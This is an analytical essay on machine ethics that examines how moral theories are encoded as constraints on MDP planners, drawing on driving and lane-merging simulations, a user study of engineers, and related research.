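Machines could easily get into such situations. A car that has just passed children at full speed because of a software fault should perhaps stop and report the fault. No exemplar has been in that state, so the alignment function permits nothing. The ice-cream case also has a counterpart. A good driver can use School Street safely because she will notice a child behind a parked van, but a car whose camera might miss the child should take the ring road. If exemplars have driven along School Street and slowed down for the crowd, the planner will still choose that route because it is faster.

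In *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, Tiberius replies to Johnson by defining right action in terms of the virtuous person's reasons instead of her acts. An honest person tells the truth for the sake of good communication and respect for others, and the liar can keep his list for the same reasons. McAleer doubts that this works, because reasons broad enough for both people to share may also justify terrible acts. For example, in the television series *Dexter*, a police detective and her step-brother, a serial killer who hunts criminals, share a commitment to justice and to making their city safer.

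A more specific reason would help the car. Following the reason "leave enough room to stop for a child", a good driver could take School Street, while a car with poor vision could take the ring road. But moral trajectories contain no reasons, so the developer would have to find them some other way.

McAleer offers four solutions of his own. In one, which builds on a suggestion by Judith Jarvis Thomson, an act is wrong if and only if a fully vicious person, acting characteristically, would do it. A vicious person wouldn't try to improve, so not trying to improve is wrong. A developer could apply this by recording bad drivers and banning the car from doing what they do. The car would then be free to act in states that nobody recorded.

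However, a reckless driver takes the short road at the junction and then stays at G. Banning both actions leaves the car with no permitted action at G, so the linear program again has no solution. Even vicious people spend much of their time doing ordinary things, so the developer has to pick out the acts that express a vice.

Another of McAleer's solutions keeps the original criterion but allows that some wrong acts are good to do. For example, he thinks a two-pack-a-day smoker who cuts down to half a pack still shouldn't smoke, but has made praiseworthy progress. An ECAS has only two labels for policies, so it would reject a policy of cutting down just as it rejects the worst policies.

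The other two solutions replace the criterion. One uses the virtues described by the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, including righteousness, which can require self-improvement. The other draws on Christine Swanton's work and counts an act as right if it respects, expresses or promotes virtue. On this view, the liar's list is right because it makes him more honest. A car could do something similar by logging its near misses so that engineers can correct it. The developer would have to require the log separately, because no human exemplar's driving would include it.

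### Learning from people one admires

Zagzebski's exemplarism offers the best philosophical support for starting with recordings. She holds that we have no criteria for goodness before we identify good people. In her view, our understanding of virtue and vice rests on finding that we want to be like some people and unlike others. Similarly, people can use the word "water" correctly because they know which stuff it refers to, even if they can't define it or describe its chemistry.

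On this view, a developer is right to record admirable people before trying to define virtue. The content of the constraint also comes from the source the theory names, admirable people, which is harder to claim for a developer's list of divine commands. This holds only if the recordings come from real people whom others have good reason to admire, rather than from a rule about speed and traffic.

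In Zagzebski's account, people identify exemplars, then compare them and work out which of their similarities matter. She doesn't suggest that before every act we ask what an exemplar would do. The alignment function includes the exemplars' actions but not the process of comparing exemplars.

*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) uses a logic that can represent beliefs, events and time to formalize part of what is missing. An agent admires another agent's action if it is pleased by the action and believes the action had positive utility. Someone whose actions produce admiration a set number of times becomes an exemplar. The learner then looks for the exemplar's traits, each of which links a type of situation to a type of action. If an exemplar is truthful when talking to Jack and when talking to Jill, the learner can infer the trait of being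 truthful when talking to anyone.

In a small simulation, an agent observes an admired seller correctly describe one item as new and another as old. The agent learns a form of honesty from this and answers accurately when asked about a different item. The program took 3.6 seconds to work out the answer.

A developer could use the same kind of generalization to fill gaps in a planner's record. If exemplars slow down for crowds on School Street and Mill Lane, the program could infer that the car should slow down for crowds on any street. Requiring several observations would also stop a single unusual trip from setting the standard. However, the program could generalize too far. An exemplar who is truthful to Jack and Jill might still lie to an axe murderer, but the program would infer a trait of truthfulness without that exception.

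Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for uncertainty and that the source of its utilities is an open question. The utilities are awkward for an exemplarist because they make admiration depend on a prior measure of how good an action's results are, whereas Zagzebski wants admiration to come before any such measure. The model also counts an agent as virtuous if enough other agents treat it as an exemplar, so an agent could qualify by deceiving the others.

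### Character as a tendency or a set of minimums

Attempts to build virtuous machines are relatively rare. Bench-Capon's *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (2020) found many implemented agents based on consequentialism and deontology, but not on virtue ethics. Jakob Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) identifies five themes in the existing work: virtue as a skill, Hursthouse's account of right action, learning from exemplars, neural networks as a model of moral thought, and the function and role of the agent.

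An ECAS draws on Hursthouse's account and on learning from exemplars, but leaves out Julia Annas's idea of virtue as a skill. In her view, a learner starts by following instructions without much thought and ends by acting from an understanding gained through experience and reflection. A planner with a fixed record cannot make that progress.

Ajay Vishwanath and colleagues focus more on training. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022), they propose that machines could develop virtues by playing role-playing games full of moral dilemmas, such as *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border inspector. They treat artificial virtues as character traits and suggest that machines may need different ones from the temperance and bravery Aristotle discussed.

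One technique they consider is affinity-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a machine for its task but penalizes it for departing from a chosen pattern of behaviour. At the junction, the pattern might be never to take the short road. If the car takes that road with probability *x* and the penalty is λ*x*², the machine maximizes

−8 + 3*x* − λ*x*²

The best *x* is 3/(2λ), provided λ is at least 1.5. With λ = 3, the car takes the short road half the time, and with λ = 15, one time in ten. No finite λ brings this frequency to zero. The method therefore gives the machine a tendency, which can extend to situations that no exemplar met, but doesn't guarantee how it will act. The method also puts the ethics back into the objective, and Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that people may see such models as consequentialist.

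*Virtue ethics in autonomous agents* presents a model without exemplars. It represents a virtue as a set of minimum levels for the relevant values, and a device is moral if every decision it makes meets all of them. Considerate driving, for example, might require a score of at least 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for punctuality. The test works in any state where the developer can score the actions, even one that nobody has recorded. But if no action on a busy street meets both minimums, the car again has no permitted action.

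### One standard or several?

Svegliato and colleagues describe virtue ethics as monistic and absolutist. A model with several minimum levels is absolutist because it allows no exceptions, but it isn't monistic because it has many values. Virtue ethics is monistic if the only question is what a virtuous person would do. But according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The good of the agent and the demandingness of morality*, pure forms of the theory are less common than pluralistic ones, which also recognize other kinds of reason, perhaps including some that utilitarians and Kantians emphasize.

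The individual virtues aren't absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an honest person as someone who regards the fact that a statement would be a lie as a strong, though perhaps not overriding, reason not to make it.

The constraint is absolutist, because a policy fails if it has any chance of taking an unrecorded action in a state it reaches. The exemplars' choices can still balance several virtues. If a kind and honest nurse softens a painful truth for a frightened patient, the robot may do the same in that state, and nobody has to assign numbers to honesty and kindness as they would under a cap on penalties. This works only where an exemplar has already faced the conflict. A list of the nurse's actions doesn't give the robot the practical wisdom it needs when another patient asks a question that no nurse has answered on record.

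## The driving experiments and the user study

In their 2021 paper, Svegliato and colleagues tried all three encodings on the same simulated car, so the encodings can be compared directly. They also asked a small group of engineers to use one of them.

### A car in a small city

The simulated city has places such as a home, a school, a train station and an office, joined by roads. At each place the car turns onto a road, which takes 5 seconds. It then observes the pedestrian traffic, which is light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2, and picks a speed. Low speed is 10 miles per hour below the limit, normal speed is at the limit, and high speed is 10 above it. Accelerating takes 2 seconds for every 10 miles per hour, and the driving time is the length of the road divided by the speed. Waiting anywhere except the goal adds 120 seconds.

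The speed limit is 25 miles per hour on city streets, 45 on county roads and 75 on highways, so a change of 10 miles per hour matters much more on a street than on a highway. The percentages below compare two careful ways of driving with always driving at high speed. They follow from these speeds and leave out the time for turning and accelerating.

| Road type | Low, normal and high speed (mph) | Extra time if the car always drives at normal speed | Extra time if it also slows down for heavy pedestrian traffic |
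|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 15, 25, 35 | 40% | 59% |
| County road | 35, 45, 55 | 22% | 29% |
| Highway | 65, 75, 85 | 13% | 17% |

### The settings and their prices

For divine command theory, Svegliato and colleagues used two kinds of forbidden state. A state is hazardous if the vehicle is on any road at high speed, and inconsiderate if it is on any road at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. One setting forbids only hazardous states, and the other forbids both kinds.

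For prima facie duties, the driving experiments used the duties of smooth and careful operation, with tolerances of 3, 6 and 9. Neglecting smooth operation has a low penalty and neglecting careful operation a high one, and both penalties vary with pedestrian traffic. The paper doesn't give their values, so readers can't tell how many violations a tolerance of 3 allows.

For virtue ethics, the cautious exemplars drive at normal speed in light pedestrian traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. The proactive exemplars avoid highways and crowded places, including the school and the college. One setting uses only the cautious exemplars and the other uses both groups.

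The table gives the price of morality for each of the car's three trips, as a percentage of the value of the optimal amoral policy. Since the rewards measure time, a price of 20% means the trip takes roughly a fifth longer.

| Theory | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No moral test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divine command theory | Hazardous states forbidden | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
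| Divine command theory | Hazardous and inconsiderate states forbidden | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious and proactive exemplars | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

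The price of divine command theory ranges from 14.55% (task 1, with only hazardous states forbidden) to 27.92% (task 3, with both kinds of state forbidden). For prima facie duties, the price ranges from 7.15% (task 2, with a tolerance of 9) to 24.30% (task 3, with a tolerance of 3). For virtue ethics, it ranges from 21.13% (task 1, with cautious exemplars alone) to 94.43% (task 2, with both groups of exemplars).

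These ranges can't be used to rank the theories by how demanding they are. On every task, the duties with a tolerance of 3 reduced the planner's performance more than the looser version of divine command theory and less than the stricter one. With a tolerance of 9, they reduced it less than both.

Svegliato and colleagues also show the car's route and speed on a trip from home to the office. With no moral test, it takes Gray Street, Service Road and Sunrise Highway, all at high speed, however many pedestrians there are. With both kinds of forbidden state, it takes the same three roads at normal or low speed. With both groups of exemplars, it avoids the highway and takes five roads.

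With the duties and a tolerance of 9, the car drives carefully except on Gray Street, where it always drives at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic and sometimes at high speed in light traffic. Given the speed limits, driving at normal instead of low speed in heavy traffic saves 96 seconds per mile on a city street but only about 7 on a highway. The penalties depend on the duty and the pedestrian traffic, and apparently not on the type of road. If Gray Street is a city street, as its name suggests, neglecting the duty of care there probably saves the most time for the same penalty, which may be why the car uses its tolerance there.

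A real developer would probably want the opposite, because pedestrians are much closer to cars on city streets than on highways. The simulation can't reflect this, since it gives both kinds of road the same 0.2 chance of heavy pedestrian traffic.

### Two theories with the same results

Divine command theory with both kinds of forbidden state leads to exactly the same losses in value as virtue ethics with cautious exemplars: 21.13%, 22.35% and 27.92%. The forbidden states leave the car free to drive at low or normal speed in light pedestrian traffic, but only at low speed in heavy traffic. The cautious exemplars always drive at the faster of the permitted speeds. The only extra option under divine command theory is therefore to drive at low speed in light traffic. The losses match because this wastes time, so the planner has no reason to do it.

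Prima facie duties should also give the same policy if the tolerance is 0, because the car must then satisfy both duties all the time. The reported prices fit this. If the price on task 1 is 21.13% at a tolerance of 0, the first 3 units of tolerance reduce it by 5.06 percentage points, the next 3 by 4.11 and the last 3 by 4.05. A linear program uses the tolerance first where it saves the most time, so the reductions shrink as its cap loosens.

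The developers' idea of good driving, which they wrote down in three different forms, accounts for most of the car's behaviour. Even the long detours under virtue ethics don't depend on that theory, because the car should take the same detours under divine command theory if a developer added highways, the school, the college and the other crowded places to the list of forbidden states.

The form of the encoding makes some difference, since only the duties have a tolerance and only they lead the car to choose its speed at random. But the simulation avoids the situations in which the three forms would differ most. The car observes the pedestrians before it picks a speed, it always has a speed that satisfies every rule, and the cautious exemplars' rule covers every road.

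A small change to the simulation would make the encodings produce different behavior. Suppose a crowd had a 1% chance of appearing after the car accelerated in light traffic. At normal speed, this would put the car in an inconsiderate state, so the stricter version of divine command theory would require it to drive at low speed on every road. Prima facie duties would let it accept the small expected penalty. Virtue ethics would let it drive at normal speed and brake when the crowd appeared, provided the exemplars had done so. This test would measure what each encoding contributes when the developer's idea of good driving stays the same.

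### Why more exemplars raised the price

When Svegliato and colleagues added the proactive exemplars to the cautious ones, the price rose on every task, from 21.13% to 40.89% on task 1 and from 22.35% to 94.43% on task 2. They describe the increase as appropriate, but it contradicts their definition, which permits an action in a state if any exemplar took it there. The cautious exemplars were willing to use every road, including highways, and those actions stay permitted when exemplars who avoid highways are added. The planner could still have chosen the policy with a price of 21.13% on task 1, so the price should not have risen.

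The most likely explanation is that the software required both traits at once, so the car had to drive at a cautious speed and also avoid highways and crowded places. The 2021 paper suggests a way to do this for a different purpose. When stakeholders disagree, a developer can combine several moral principles and require a policy to satisfy all of them. If the software treated the two groups of exemplars as two such principles, adding the second could only narrow the choice of policies.

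Alternatively, the software may have let the car take any action in states the exemplars didn't cover. If the cautious recordings contained only choices of speed, they would not limit which road the car took. Adding the proactive recordings, which do contain choices of road, would then limit its route. This behavior would also depart from the printed definition, which forbids any action that no exemplar took.

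Requiring both traits is arguably closer to virtue ethics than the definition is, because someone who drives slowly past a crowd but takes a detour past a school as the children leave isn't fully considerate. But recordings alone wouldn't be enough to combine the traits. If the cautious driver used only the highway and the proactive driver used only back streets, the two sets of recordings would have no action in common. Somebody has to state each trait as a general rule, as Svegliato and colleagues did, before it can be inferred that the car should drive cautiously on back streets.

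The size of the increase depends mostly on the map. On task 3, it is less than 2.4 percentage points. The loss from forbidding only high speed is also greatest on task 3, which suggests that the fastest route there relies more on slow roads and less on highways, so avoiding highways would add little to the loss. The 94.43% on task 2 is likewise due mainly to the length of the detour rather than to how demanding the exemplars are.

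### Seven engineers and two ways to enforce a rule

The user study tested whether the method helps developers avoid mistakes. Svegliato and colleagues recruited seven planning and robotics experts who had experience with MDPs but not with ethics. Each expert did two tasks in random order. For both, they received a finished model for driving to the office from anywhere in the city, along with the same moral requirements. The car could drive at high speed in light pedestrian traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, "at most once in expectation". It could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic. In one task the experts enforced these requirements by changing the rewards, and in the other by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance.

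With the duties, every policy satisfied the requirements and was the best such policy for the task. With the rewards, most policies failed. Some were faster but had more than one violation per trip, and others had less than one but were slower than necessary. The experts took 24 minutes on average with the duties and 45 minutes with the rewards.

The choice of requirements favoured the duties, because "at most once in expectation" is a limit on an expected total, as is the duties constraint. An expert could give each lesser violation a penalty of 1 and set the tolerance to 1. A very large penalty would be enough in practice for the violation that must never happen, because the planner could save more time by using its tolerance on the lesser violations.

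Such a limit is much harder to express with rewards. As at the junction, raising a penalty may have no effect until it passes a threshold, after which the car stops committing that violation altogether. A penalty that produces one violation on a short trip may also produce four on a longer one, because if speeding on one street is worth the penalty, so is speeding on four similar streets. The experts had to choose rewards that worked from every starting place, whereas the duties constraint automatically gives each trip the same allowance.

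This is an advantage for developers whose requirements are limits of this kind, but the study doesn't show that the method is generally easier to use. If the requirements had been absolute bans, the experts could have enforced them with one large penalty for each forbidden combination of speed and traffic, and the two methods might have taken about the same time. Nashed and colleagues later tested other moral principles on cars merging into one lane. They still considered the approach better than changing rewards, but found it hard to predict exactly which policy a principle would produce.

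Seven people is also a small sample. Each person tried both methods, which reduces the effect of differences in skill, but whoever changed the rewards second already knew the driving model. Random order helps, though seven people cannot split evenly between two orders. Svegliato and colleagues report only the mean times, and a mean difference of 21 minutes could come from two or three people who struggled badly with the rewards. If all seven had been faster with the duties, that would be fairly strong evidence, since chance alone would make all seven favour the same method only once in 64 such studies.

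In the simulations, each policy the experts made with the duties averaged exactly one violation per trip over ten trips. The requirement allowed at most one, and the planner used the whole allowance to save time. A company that wrote "at most once" to tolerate an occasional lapse would get a car that breaks the rule about once per trip.

The study measured how well engineers could turn a specification into behaviour. That matters for any moral theory, but it doesn't support one encoding of a theory over another. Nobody in the study judged whether the duties encoding was faithful to Ross. The experts had no training in ethics and received the requirements already written.

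*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) shows how a study can check the content as well. Its method enforces social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules while a machine is running. Domain experts judged the rules in a series of interviews, and the researchers revised the rules as the interviews progressed. The experts found them generally clear, correct and in line with ethical considerations, but asked for some clarifications and changes, though the last expert suggested only minor adjustments. Separate experiments tested whether the software enforced the rules and how much computing time it added. An ECAS study could similarly ask moral philosophers to judge the ethical context and the resulting policies before measuring how quickly engineers can enter the numbers.

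### The software and later tests

Svegliato and colleagues ran all their experiments with Morality.js, their open-source software library. It includes a dashboard where a user can draw a grid and compare the best policy with and without a moral test. They used this dashboard for the 2020 demonstration, in which a robot crosses a library under two duties, Quiet Operation and Personal Space. The robot moves one square at a time and has a small chance of slipping sideways. It takes a longer path to avoid being too loud or too close to people, which reduces its performance by 15.2%.

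The duties encoding is a sensible choice here because the robot can slip. If the only route to the goal passed within one slip of a reader, a total ban on squares next to people would leave the robot with no permitted policy, whereas a tolerance could allow the small risk.

In the sample code for *morality*, the forbidden states for divine command theory are 0, 4 and 10. If the library numbers the squares row by row from zero, these are three corners of the grid, and the goal is in the fourth.

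As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the driving simulation or the user study. A replication would need the penalties and the discount factor, which the paper doesn't give. The code in the *morality* library might help, but the library has only two listed maintainers and infrequent releases.

Later researchers have mostly proposed other designs and tried them on other problems. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, argue that earlier planners, including the ECAS, are not generic enough. Their model records which moral values each step promotes or violates, then looks for the policies that do the least harm and, among those, the ones that do the most good. They illustrate it with three routes through a diagram of eight states. The planner ranks a route with one unit of harm and two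 of good above one with two of harm and three of good. The example shows how the ranking works but doesn't compare the model's performance with that of an ECAS.

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) return to driving in *The Ethical Decision Head*, but they put the ethics into the reward, which Svegliato and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their car learns from either a utilitarian reward for minimizing casualties or a Kantian one for staying on course, and they report that the two theories were not equally learnable under human supervision. This comparison also depends on how the developers specified each theory. A Kantian might well object that a duty to stay on course is a rule about steering, and that a different Kantian rule could have been easier or harder to learn.

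## Utilitarianism, the Golden Rule and the veil of ignorance as constraints

Act utilitarianism tells an agent to do whatever is best for everyone affected. The planner has to compare how these people will fare, so a developer must specify who they are and what is good for them, which a list of forbidden states doesn't require. Nashed and colleagues therefore added models of other agents to the ECAS and used them to write constraints for act utilitarianism, the Golden Rule and the veil of ignorance.

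### Who counts

The moral community is the set of agents whose interests count in a moral judgement. The developer represents it by giving each member *i* a set of states and a value function, Vᵢ, which measures how good each state is for that member.

Nashed and colleagues call a system inclusive if it has such a model for every member, selective if it has models for only some, and exclusive if it has none. The encodings of divine command theory, prima facie duties and virtue ethics are exclusive, but they still protect some interests more than others. A duty to tell the truth covers only beings that can communicate. A duty to stay in lane helps other motorists but may do little for cyclists or for someone unloading a van. Nashed and colleagues think developers are less likely to forget people when they have to model each one.

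The label "inclusive" is weaker than it sounds because it depends on how the developer defines the community. For their traffic example, Nashed and colleagues name cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers and emergency vehicles as reasonable members, but include only motorists for simplicity. A system with a model of every motorist would count as inclusive if the developer defined the community as motorists.

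For utilitarianism and the Golden Rule, the planner also has to predict how its actions will affect the others. The developer supplies two functions for each member. The correspondence function, pᵢ(s, sᵢ), gives the probability that the member is in state sᵢ when the machine is in state *s*. The impact function, fᵢ(s, s′, sᵢ, sᵢ′), gives the probability that the machine's move from *s* to *s′* will move the member from sᵢ to sᵢ′. For example, if a car is first in its lane, nobody else can be first in that lane. When it merges, the cars behind it move up by one.

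With these functions the planner can calculate each member's expected value now, Cᵢ, and after the machine takes action *a*, Fᵢ:

Cᵢ(s) = Σ pᵢ(s, sᵢ) Vᵢ(sᵢ), summed over sᵢ

Fᵢ(s, a) = Σ pᵢ(s, sᵢ) T(s, a, s′) fᵢ(s, s′, sᵢ, sᵢ′) Vᵢ(sᵢ′), summed over sᵢ, s′ and sᵢ′

Suppose two lanes narrow to one, and a car with right of way is at the front of its lane. It can continue or let the other lane go first. Ana is waiting in the other lane, and Ben is behind the car. Each person's value is minus the number of minutes until they get past the merge.

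| Driver | Now | If the car continues | If the car allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −3 | −5 | −1 |
| Ben | −5 | −5 | −6 |
| Total | −8 | −10 | −7 |

### Act utilitarianism within a tolerance

The utilitarian principle permits an action if the members' total value afterwards is within a tolerance, τ, of the highest total available:

Σᵢ Fᵢ(s, π(s)) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ Fᵢ(s, a) − τ, for every state s

At the merge, allowing gives a total of −7 and continuing gives −10. With a tolerance below 3, the car has to allow. With a tolerance of 3 or more, both actions are permitted, and the car continues because that completes its own task faster. Some action always has the highest total, so the system is always realizable.

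In the linear program, the occupancy measure of every action that fails this test must be zero. The members' value functions are fixed numbers, so the planner can work out the failing actions before it solves anything, and utilitarianism doesn't need a nonlinear constraint. The drawback is that Ana's −5 is based on a particular future for her, whatever the car does next. The planner predicts one step and relies on a fixed estimate for everything later. *Bounded Morality* (2026) similarly models moral theories in general as different restrictions on how an agent simplifies the world and how far ahead it looks.

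Because the planner looks one step at a time, the tolerance also applies separately to each step. With a tolerance of 3, a car that meets ten such merges can leave the other drivers 30 minutes worse off in total than they could have been. A joint model of all the drivers would allow a limit on the whole trip. The planner could then solve two linear programs, as it could for duties, first to find the greatest total value and then to maximize task value among policies within τ of it. But if the car and four other drivers have 100 states each, the joint model has 100⁵, or ten billion, states.

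A utilitarian would object more basically that the car uses the tolerance for its own task, as it does the cap on neglected duties, so it may delay the others by three minutes to save itself one second. In the ECAS, the utilitarian test excludes some policies, and the car then chooses the one that is best for its task from those that remain. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) instead applies other moral principles first to exclude some options, and treats maximizing everyone's expected utility among the rest as one necessary condition of ethical action.

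*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) compares an agent's ordinary reward to self-interest and argues that morality needs a separate reward function. On this account, the moral policy is the one that scores highest on the moral function. By that standard, a car that uses its whole tolerance to save time behaves acceptably at most, even if its policy satisfies the constraints.

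The total may also leave out the car's own passenger. Nashed and colleagues describe the moral community in their experiment as all *other* vehicles nearby, but they also give it four members, which is the total number of cars in two lanes of two. Leaving the passenger out can reverse the verdict. Suppose the passenger gets through in one minute if the car continues and in five if it allows. The total for all three people is −11 if the car continues and −12 if it allows, so a utilitarian would continue. If the constraint leaves out the passenger and the tolerance is below 3, it forbids continuing. The developer can fix this by adding the passenger to the moral community.

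### The Golden Rule without the change of places

The Golden Rule principle limits the loss to each member separately:

Cᵢ(s) − Fᵢ(s, π(s)) ≤ τ, for every state s and every member i

If the car continues, Ana loses two minutes and Ben loses none, while letting Ana in makes Ben lose one minute. With a tolerance below 1, neither action satisfies the Golden Rule. From 1 up to 2, only letting Ana in does, and from 2 upwards both do. At a tolerance of 2.5, the car may therefore continue under the Golden Rule but not under utilitarianism, because the Golden Rule does not count the two minutes Ana would gain if the car let her in.

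The principle compares each member's value with what it was a moment earlier, but that value can change as time passes, whatever the car does. A driver ten minutes from home would normally be nine minutes away a minute later. If the car holds her up for that minute, she is still ten minutes away, so her value hasn't fallen and the principle allows the delay even at zero tolerance. If a patient in an ambulance is getting worse every minute, however, every action may violate the principle, including getting out of the way. A fairer test would compare each member's value with what it would have been if the car had taken the best action for that member. By that measure, continuing lowers Ana's value by 4.

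The Golden Rule usually depends on what you yourself would want. Understanding Humanism's *What's wrong with the Golden Rule* gives a common wording, that you should treat other people as you would want to be treated in their situation. The formula that encodes the rule as a constraint includes the other people's values but not what the agent would want.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) distinguishes three versions of the Golden Rule. In the first, agents consult their own preferences about how others should treat them. In the second, they consult the preferences of the people they affect, which is roughly what the planner does. The third is recursive, because agents apply the rule to others in the way they would want others to apply it to them. The paper criticizes the second version for losing this recursion.

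Consulting other people's preferences helps when tastes differ. In Philosophy Now's *The Golden Rule Revisited*, an elderly mother asks for news of a son who has died in an accident. Some people in her position would want the truth and others would not, so someone deciding whether to tell her may misjudge her wishes if they consult only their own.

But an old objection to the first version also applies to the planner. Kant pointed out that under this rule, a judge who wouldn't want to go to prison could never send anyone there. The criminal doesn't want to go either, so a limit on each member's losses lets the criminal veto the sentence. A defender of the Golden Rule can reply that the judge should ask what treatment would be fair if the judge had committed the crime, but the planner can't apply that test.

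The constraint is also closer to the negative form of the Golden Rule, which only forbids treating others in ways you would dislike being treated. A car that drives past a stranded motorist may leave his value unchanged and so satisfy the constraint, even though the car's owner would want help in the same situation.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a learning agent that imagines itself in another's place. A simulated robot shares a room with a cat, and either can injure the other in a collision. The robot learns the value of its own situations, then imagines a state in which it and the cat have swapped places and uses its own values to judge the cat's position. It chooses actions by a weighted average of the two values. Robots that put less weight on their own value injured the cat less often. They learned more slowly, partly because an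 injured cat leaves the room and stops being a danger, but they eventually learned to survive without harming it.

Imagining the swap works here because collisions are bad for both. It would work less well for a robot that values batteries and a cat that values food. The weighted average also puts the ethics back into the objective. A developer who wanted to keep it in a constraint could instead use the swap to estimate the members' value functions. Nashed and colleagues in effect did this in their traffic experiment, where every driver has the same value function as the car. The first two versions of the rule then agree, so the experiment can't show how much the choice between them matters.

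### The veil of ignorance as a test of equality

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment about justice in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own class, wealth, talents or idea of a good life. Rawls explains in *Justice as Fairness* that this prevents anyone from tailoring the principles to their own circumstances.

For the planner, the developer lists the features of a state that count as personal, such as which lane the car is in. Two states match if all their other features are the same. A policy passes if

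|V^π(s) − Vᵢ(sᵢ)| ≤ τ, whenever s matches a state sᵢ of a member i

Suppose the first car in the lane with right of way has a value of −2, and the first driver in the other lane has a value of −6. With the lane hidden, their states match, and their values differ by 4. If the tolerance is 1, the car fails the constraint. It can pass by sitting still until its own value falls to −5, but this helps nobody, because the other driver's value doesn't depend on what the car does. A car that lets so many people in that its value falls to −8 also fails, because its value is then more than 1 below the other driver's.

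Rawls's parties would have no reason to choose such a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they don't envy each other and wouldn't give up advantages to stop others from having more. One of the principles he expects them to choose permits economic inequalities that most benefit the worst-off members of society.

The parties also choose principles for basic institutions, such as the constitution and the law of property, rather than what to do at a particular merge. In a closer equivalent, road users would agree on a merging rule without knowing which lane they would be in. They might well choose to take turns. A developer could then give the planner this rule as a duty.

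Rawls's veil hides people's desires as well as their positions. The economist John Harsanyi used a thinner veil, behind which the chooser knows everyone's desires but not which person they will turn out to be. The planner compares value functions, so it is closer to Harsanyi's chooser. But Harsanyi's chooser would maximize average value, which at the merge means continuing, since the three people's values total −11 if the car continues and −12 if it allows. Maximizing the lowest value would also favour continuing, because that value is −5 if the car continues and −6 if it allows. This second standard only borrows an idea from Rawls, whose theory wasn't about waiting times in traffic. Unlike the test of equality, neither standard gives the car a reason to make itself worse off when nobody gains.

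Another problem is that the veil constraint doesn't express the principle in the program Nashed and colleagues use. They add it to the primal linear program, which solves for the values of states. That program never sets a state's value below the best that any policy can achieve from it, so it can't represent the car that sits still. With values of −2 and −6 and a tolerance of 1, it has no solution, although some policy satisfies the principle. If the car is the one worse off, the program can assign its state a value that no policy achieves.

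### The lane-merging experiment

Nashed and colleagues compared the three principles in a simulation of two lanes, each with two places, merging into one. A car's state records its lane, its place in the queue, whether it is moving, and how many cars have yet to merge from each lane. Every car loses 1 each time step until it gets through. A car with right of way can continue or allow, and with no moral test it always continues. The table lists the tolerances that lead to each kind of policy; a mixed policy allows in some states and continues in others.

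| Principle | No policy passes | Always allow | Mixed | Always continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | never | below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | from 3.80 |
| Golden Rule | never | never | below 0.48 | from 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, with added accident risk | below 0.50 | never | never | from 0.50 |
| Veil hiding the lane | below 1.69 | never | never | from 1.69 |
| Veil hiding whether the car is moving | below 1.50 | never | never | from 1.50 |
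| Veil hiding both | below 1.78 | never | never | from 1.78 |

The same tolerance means different things in different rows. For utilitarianism, it limits the total loss across several drivers, relative to the best action. For the Golden Rule, it limits one driver's loss relative to the moment before. The Golden Rule lets the car continue in some states even at zero tolerance, as one would expect if the other drivers' progress through the queue offsets some of the delay the car causes them.

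In the version with added accident risk, at least one state has no action safe enough for a tolerance below 0.50. Nashed and colleagues welcome this failure as a warning to rethink the system. But if a developer raised the tolerance from 0.49 to 0.50 instead, the car would always continue and the accident risk would remain.

In these results, the veil never makes the car more considerate, because the planner either finds no policy or returns the same one as with no moral constraint. Nashed and colleagues note that their solutions could also yield policies that choose actions at random, but they report only those that don't. The primal program should produce this pattern when all drivers share one value function. In that case, the 1.69 is probably just the largest difference in value between matching states in the two lanes.

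To test how much the results depend on the models of other drivers, they replaced the correspondence functions, the impact functions or both with uniform guesses. Without informative impact functions, the car always continued, at every tolerance under both utilitarianism and the Golden Rule. The reason is clearest for utilitarianism. If the planner has no information about how its actions affect anyone, all actions have the same total, so they all pass. A developer who saw only that the policy had passed a utilitarian test with zero tolerance could not tell that the test had excluded no actions.

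With uniform correspondence functions, the planner can no longer determine where the other drivers are. The utilitarian car then had a mixed policy up to a tolerance of 23.43, instead of always allowing at tolerances below 1.80. Under the Golden Rule, no policy satisfied the constraint at tolerances below 60. Poor information about others can make a constraint useless or impossible to satisfy, depending on which information is missing and which principle the developer chose.

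The three constraints also require different amounts of computation. With 100 states for each agent, four members and two actions, the published upper bounds are about 2.4 billion operations for the Golden Rule and 4.8 billion for utilitarianism, but only 120,000 for a veil that hides one feature. Nashed and colleagues generated policies for a problem of about that size in under a second, because most transitions are impossible and the planner can skip them. They also timed larger problems, with up to 14 cars and over 1,700 states per car.

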